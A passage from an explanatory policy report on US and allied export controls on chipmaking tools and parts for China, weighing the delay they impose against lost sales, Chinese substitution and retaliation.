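- Chinese substitutes: Beijing RSLaser could replace some of the lasers in foreign lithography machines.
- Replacing the machine: Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, although ChinaTalk expects lower throughput and doubts that China could replace whole fleets quickly.

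The last of these isn't available for lithography. Losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, according to ChinaTalk. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't even keep its deep-ultraviolet machines running without ASML's servicing. That is less certain, because ASML's local engineers could service the machines for other employers. China has also been preparing for a shortage of parts. Chinese customers bought 70% of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold in 2024, and any surplus machines can be used for spare parts.

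Lawmakers also worry that foreign spare parts let Chinese companies copy the designs, as SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, noted in a post on the February letter. A ban would stop those companies from getting new models to study, but they could still study the thousands of valves and generators already in Chinese plants.

### Whether the delay is worth the cost

#### What the controls have gained

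As evidence of success, McGuire told the hearing that China's most advanced logic chips were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. McGuire added that China still couldn't make anything better than 7-nanometre chips at scale, and that its best AI chips had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American ones. The Select Committee quoted a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American companies would make and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States alone. Another analysis it cited put Huawei's output at 800,000, so the estimates are rough, but the gap is very large on either figure.

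Controls on parts account for little of the limit on China's chip production so far. The main reason China is stuck at 7 nanometres is the Dutch refusal to sell it extreme-ultraviolet machines, which dates from 2019, three years before the first broad US controls on parts. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limited Huawei's output. None of these figures shows what would have happened if BIS had controlled the tools but not the parts. The case for controlling parts concerns the next stage, in which China builds the tools itself.

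#### Whether controls speed up substitution

China had spent heavily on its own toolmakers since 2014, but Chinese tools had only about 10–15% of the home market before the controls tightened. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, CSIS, 2026) attributes this to low demand, because Chinese chipmakers preferred better foreign equipment. The controls gave them a reason to buy Chinese tools in case they lost access to foreign suppliers. People in the Chinese industry agree that the restrictions sped up its growth, and now complain that it has too many companies, according to Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026).

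The Select Committee replies that Beijing was already giving this goal top priority, and that Chinese toolmakers may have as much money as they can use. This doesn't address the critics' claim, which is about customers. The committee itself says that toolmakers can't succeed without customers who buy their machines and help to improve them.

The better argument for controls is that they have so far been too narrow. If the United States blocks only a few tools, China can concentrate on copying those while its plants run on the tools it can still buy. If the United States blocks nearly all of them, China has to develop them all at once, with fewer working plants in which to test them.

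The same reasoning applies to parts, and it counts against controlling only a few American ones. A ban on American generators alone lets a Chinese generator maker compete to supply tools whose other parts are still excellent foreign ones, which is close to an ideal way to learn. A broad allied ban would hurt Chinese toolmakers much more, but it would also give Chinese parts makers the entire home market.

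It is uncertain how much the controls still add to demand for Chinese suppliers. In late 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly began requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so Chinese toolmakers will have customers with or without US controls. For tools, the critics' point is probably weaker now than it was in 2022. It may still be strong for parts, because a Chinese etcher with a German generator presumably counts as domestic, so the toolmaker can keep buying the German part.

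#### Sales and retaliation

The three big American toolmakers each earned more than 30% of their sales in China in fiscal 2025. DQIndia's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom* reports that, before BIS suspended the rule on affiliates, Applied Materials expected that rule alone to cost it about $600 million in fiscal 2026. The Select Committee argues that companies recover much of what they lose, because chip demand that China can't meet leads to new plants elsewhere, and it quotes a former ASML chief executive and the head of KLA in support. A parts maker would recover some sales in the same way if a plant went up in Texas instead of Shanghai, because Lam would need generators for its etchers. But the Colorado supplier would recover none of its lost sales if the Shanghai plant went ahead with Chinese etchers and German generators.

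Allied companies may lose Chinese sales even if their governments refuse to adopt controls. The five largest Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell by 10% in the year to March 2026, the first drop on record, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Chinese competitors were already taking some of their business. This weakens the commercial argument for delaying controls but doesn't remove it, because a company would rather lose 10% of its Chinese sales than nearly all of them.

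Retaliation could do more harm than lost sales, and it can reach industries unrelated to chip equipment. Benson and Linafelter cite Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of ordinary chips. US pressure over the affiliates rule helped prompt the Dutch government to take control of the company, China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. In April 2026 China also combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single legal framework.

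They also warn about memory chips, whose prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. CXMT and Yangtze Memory rely heavily on ASML machines, so cutting off equipment or servicing would reduce their output during a worldwide shortage. A ban on spare parts would also reduce the memory supply, and a more effective ban would reduce it further. A ban on parts for new Chinese tools would have a smaller immediate effect.

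Benson and Linafelter would rather keep selling to China, so that it stays dependent and the United States keeps its leverage. Their argument has some force for products that China shows no sign of replacing, but it is less persuasive for etching and deposition, where Beijing is paying its companies to end the dependence anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that export controls "have bought us some time" and that the question was how to use it, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In hearing, Congress says China stealing American AI models*.

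The case for controls differs from part to part. Lithography optics and light sources have few suppliers, China is years from matching the best of them, and the machines that use them are the main limit on its production of advanced chips. A control that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also enforced could cause a substantial delay, and might be worth some retaliation. The case for banning exports of ordinary generators from the United States alone is much weaker, because a Chinese toolmaker can order one from Aachen, Germany, instead. If Germany and Japan joined that ban, it would slow Chinese toolmakers for as long as Chinese generators remained worse, which could be several years for the fastest models but only a short time for the simplest.
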